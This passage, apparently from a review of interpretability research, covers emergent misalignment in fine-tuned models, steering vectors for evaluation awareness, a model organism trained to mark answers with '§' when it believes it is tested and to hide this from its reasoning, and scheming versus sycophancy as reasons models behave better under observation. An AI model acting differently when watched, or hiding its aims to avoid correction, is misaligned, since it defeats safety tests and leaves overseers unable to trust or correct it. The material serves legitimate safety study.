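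The effect of suppressing a persona during training also depends on the method. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, with one training run per condition, in which steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that subtracting the direction pushed the activation's value along it below zero and that training then compensated, whereas projecting the direction out leaves that value at zero.

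Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a generally evil persona. Their fine-tuned models were less harmful on prompts further from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between harm and distance on a broader set of prompts. When they told the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, but it ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, so prompted personas don't follow a single pattern.

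Both accounts can be partly right. Fine-tuning could shift activations along an existing persona subspace, but shift them further on prompts that resemble the training data. We can't tell from Nadaf's results whether insecure code works the same way. In that study, fine-tuning on insecure code produced only 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers, while the version framed as a security course produced 4.5–8.0%. Betley and colleagues found the opposite order.

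### Do the fine-tunes share attention heads?

Even if two models have similar misalignment directions, different parts of each model could be writing to them. Haseeb and Tahir tested this in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the activation at layer 23 towards the fine-tune's misalignment direction.

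Three of the 368 heads appeared in the top five for all three fine-tunes. If each top five were an independent random draw, we would expect about 0.001 heads to appear in all three. But the top fives weren't independent, because the fine-tunes started from the same model and all three directions came from the same pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, which the medical model had written. This could make the directions, and so the selected heads, look more alike.

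Haseeb and Tahir then ran a test that didn't depend only on the ranking. They replaced the output of each model's five selected heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. With these replacements in place, each model answered nine new prompts 16 times each.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers, unchanged (%) | Selected heads replaced (%) | Random heads replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
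| Medical advice | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 |
| Financial advice | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 |
| Extreme sports | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 |

Coherence did not fall, so the heads matter for misalignment specifically, at least on these prompts. The test swaps head outputs between models, so every output comes from a real model reading the same text. The medical fine-tune depends on its selected heads much less than the other two fine-tunes do, so the rest of its misalignment must have other sources.

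Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the three shared heads have the same function across fine-tunes by moving their outputs from one fine-tune into another. On average, the donor's outputs restored 59–119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. This test used prewritten answers to the same nine prompts. Because all three datasets contain advice, the test can't show whether the heads would have a similar effect in an insecure-code model, where the direction failed to transfer.

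### Steering evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's representation that it is being tested. It concerns developers because safety tests are misleading if a model behaves better during them than in ordinary use. Sometimes a model's written reasoning mentions the test, which researchers call verbalised awareness. A model could also represent that it is being tested without mentioning it.

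Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026) computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair addresses the model as if a real user were present, and the other as if an AI evaluator were. They scored replies for verbalised awareness from 0 (none) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour to the test). Without steering, at least 93.9% of each model's replies scored 0.

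Pushing activations towards the evaluation side raised the average score by up to 0.7 in Olmo3-7B Think, 0.2 in Olmo3-32B Think and 1.5 in Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many combinations of layer and dose produced empty replies. Pushing them the other way rarely lowered the score, because it was already close to zero.

Heidari and colleagues take the average score of 1.5 to mean that some awareness appears on any prompt. An average can't show this, since half the replies could score 3 and the other half 0. At full strength, the added vector was also as long as a typical activation, which makes off-distribution activations likely. As with the directions from instructed deception, adding the vector may work like inserting the sentence about an evaluator.

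The same direction distinguished benchmark prompts from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. Yet its value on a prompt hardly predicted whether the reply would mention a test. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any model, and in four of the six it was no higher than for random directions. The models rarely mentioned tests, which limits this comparison.

### Prompts against vectors

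To study evaluation awareness that a model doesn't mention, researchers need some other sign of it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built such a sign into a version of Qwen3.5-27B. A model organism is a model trained to have a particular property so that researchers can study it. Donnelly and colleagues trained theirs on invented documents about a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated, then trained it further to stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning.

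The researchers then tried to change how often the symbol appeared, either with a sentence in the system prompt or by adding a vector at six layers. These are the percentages of answers with the symbol:

| Test set | No steering | Prompt: an evaluation | Vector: evaluation | Prompt: not an evaluation | Prompt: deployment | Vector: deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
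| EvalAwareBench | 11.7 | 70.8 | 56.4 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 98.3 | 90.6 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2 | 83.3 | 62.6 | 0.9 | 61.0 | 37.9 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 37.5 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 0.9 |

Telling the model that it was or wasn't being evaluated usually had a much larger effect than the vector. But the vector had a larger effect than a prompt that described the situation as deployment, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. Donnelly and colleagues chose vector strengths that didn't harm performance, 10–12% of the activation's length at each layer. A stronger vector might have narrowed the gap with the evaluation prompts but made the model's answers worse.

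The prompt had another advantage because the invented documents stated the rule in words. A sentence saying that the interaction is an evaluation matches that rule directly, so the symbol may partly track what the prompt says about testing. The symbol appeared more often on prompts where the original model had commented on an exam-like question, but slightly less often where that model had suspected that someone was testing its intentions.

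The vector that steered best was a poor detector. Just before the model began its reasoning, the vector's AUROC for predicting the symbol was 0.48 on WildChat, 0.49 on EvalAwareBench and 0.44 on a third dataset, all close to chance. It reached 0.93 on BBH, but the first word of the prompt alone gave 0.97 there. The direction can therefore change the behaviour even though its ordinary value barely predicts when the behaviour will occur. This is hard to reconcile with mediation at that layer and position, although the value at a later token might predict the behaviour better.

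### When awareness overlaps with refusal

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic suppressed activations related to evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and misbehaviour increased. One reading is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised the test, which assumes that the intervention changed its behaviour by reducing its awareness of being tested.

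*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an awareness vector may also overlap the refusal direction. Suppose the vector has length 10 and a cosine of 0.2 with that direction. Subtracting it lowers the activation's value along the refusal direction by 10 × 0.2 = 2. The model would then answer a request that had been less than 2 above the refusal threshold, even if awareness of being tested had no effect on its refusals. It would also mention testing less often, so reduced awareness would appear to have caused the drop in refusals.

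Safety tests for chat models often measure refusal, so this confound affects the outcome researchers care about. Random controls can't rule it out, as with any direction that doesn't isolate the intended concept.

Feng and colleagues tried to separate the two effects in QwQ-32B by controlling the activity of neurons, the entries of an MLP's hidden activation. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. They found the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences in the same piece of the model's reasoning. They then held each of those neurons at its average activity over the other sentences.

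In QwQ and three versions of Olmo 3, holding 5,000 neurons this way cut the share of responses that mentioned testing from 12.6–51.8% to at most 1.4%. Holding random neurons had little effect. Holding the 5,000 neurons also reduced QwQ's refusals of harmful requests.

QwQ no longer mentioning tests explains little of that fall. On questions where its reasoning mentioned no test with or without the intervention, holding 30,000 neurons still lowered refusals from 56.5% to 46.4%, while holding random neurons lowered them to 54.5%.

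Feng and colleagues next protected the refusal direction. They ablated it from the change that the intervention made to each MLP's output, which left the MLP's contribution along that direction as it was. Mentions of testing stayed near zero, but some refusals came back. Comparing the two interventions let them divide the original fall in refusals into three parts:

- 4–10% occurred in responses that would have mentioned a test. This share is so small that it could be zero.
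- About half (48–57%) came from the neurons' contribution along the refusal direction.
- The other 39–47% came from awareness the model didn't mention or from any other internal change.

The last share is therefore an upper limit on the effect of unmentioned awareness. Some of it may still come from refusal, because the protected direction is a difference of means, and the work on refusal cones showed that other directions can also control refusal. During the intervention, a probe's score for unmentioned awareness, measured before the reasoning began, fell by 1.98, but intervening on random neurons also lowered it by 1.07.

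The middle share also has two possible explanations. The neurons may add to the refusal direction whenever a request is harmful, in which case their effect on refusal has nothing to do with awareness. Or they may become active because the model recognises a test, and then push towards refusal. Awareness would then cause refusal through the same contribution that Feng and colleagues protected. The division shows how the intervention lowered refusals, but not which explanation is right. Swapping the neurons' activity between two versions of the same harmful request, one with signs of a test and one without, would come closer to distinguishing them.

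### Sycophancy and scheming features

Concepts other than refusal can also get mixed up with evaluation awareness. When a model behaves better under observation, a common explanation is that it is scheming, or hiding its aims to avoid correction. Baek and colleagues propose sycophancy as an alternative explanation, in which the model does what it expects AI researchers to want.

They steered GPT-OSS-20B with two groups of sparse autoencoder features. The sycophancy group contained the features most active on prompts about what evaluators want, performing for an audience, and receiving ratings. They chose the scheming group the same way, using prompts about getting caught, protecting goals, and effects on training. To measure evaluation awareness, they told the model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, whenever a request looked like a test. The score was how accurately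 the hints separated requests written in the style of an AI researcher from those in the style of an ordinary user.

Both groups raised this score by a similar amount, so steering gives no reason to prefer scheming over sycophancy as the explanation. Baek and colleagues say their results don't rule out scheming. Feature selection may partly explain the similarity. A prompt about being rated and a prompt about being caught both describe someone watching the model, so both groups could contain features for observation that raise awareness regardless of their label.
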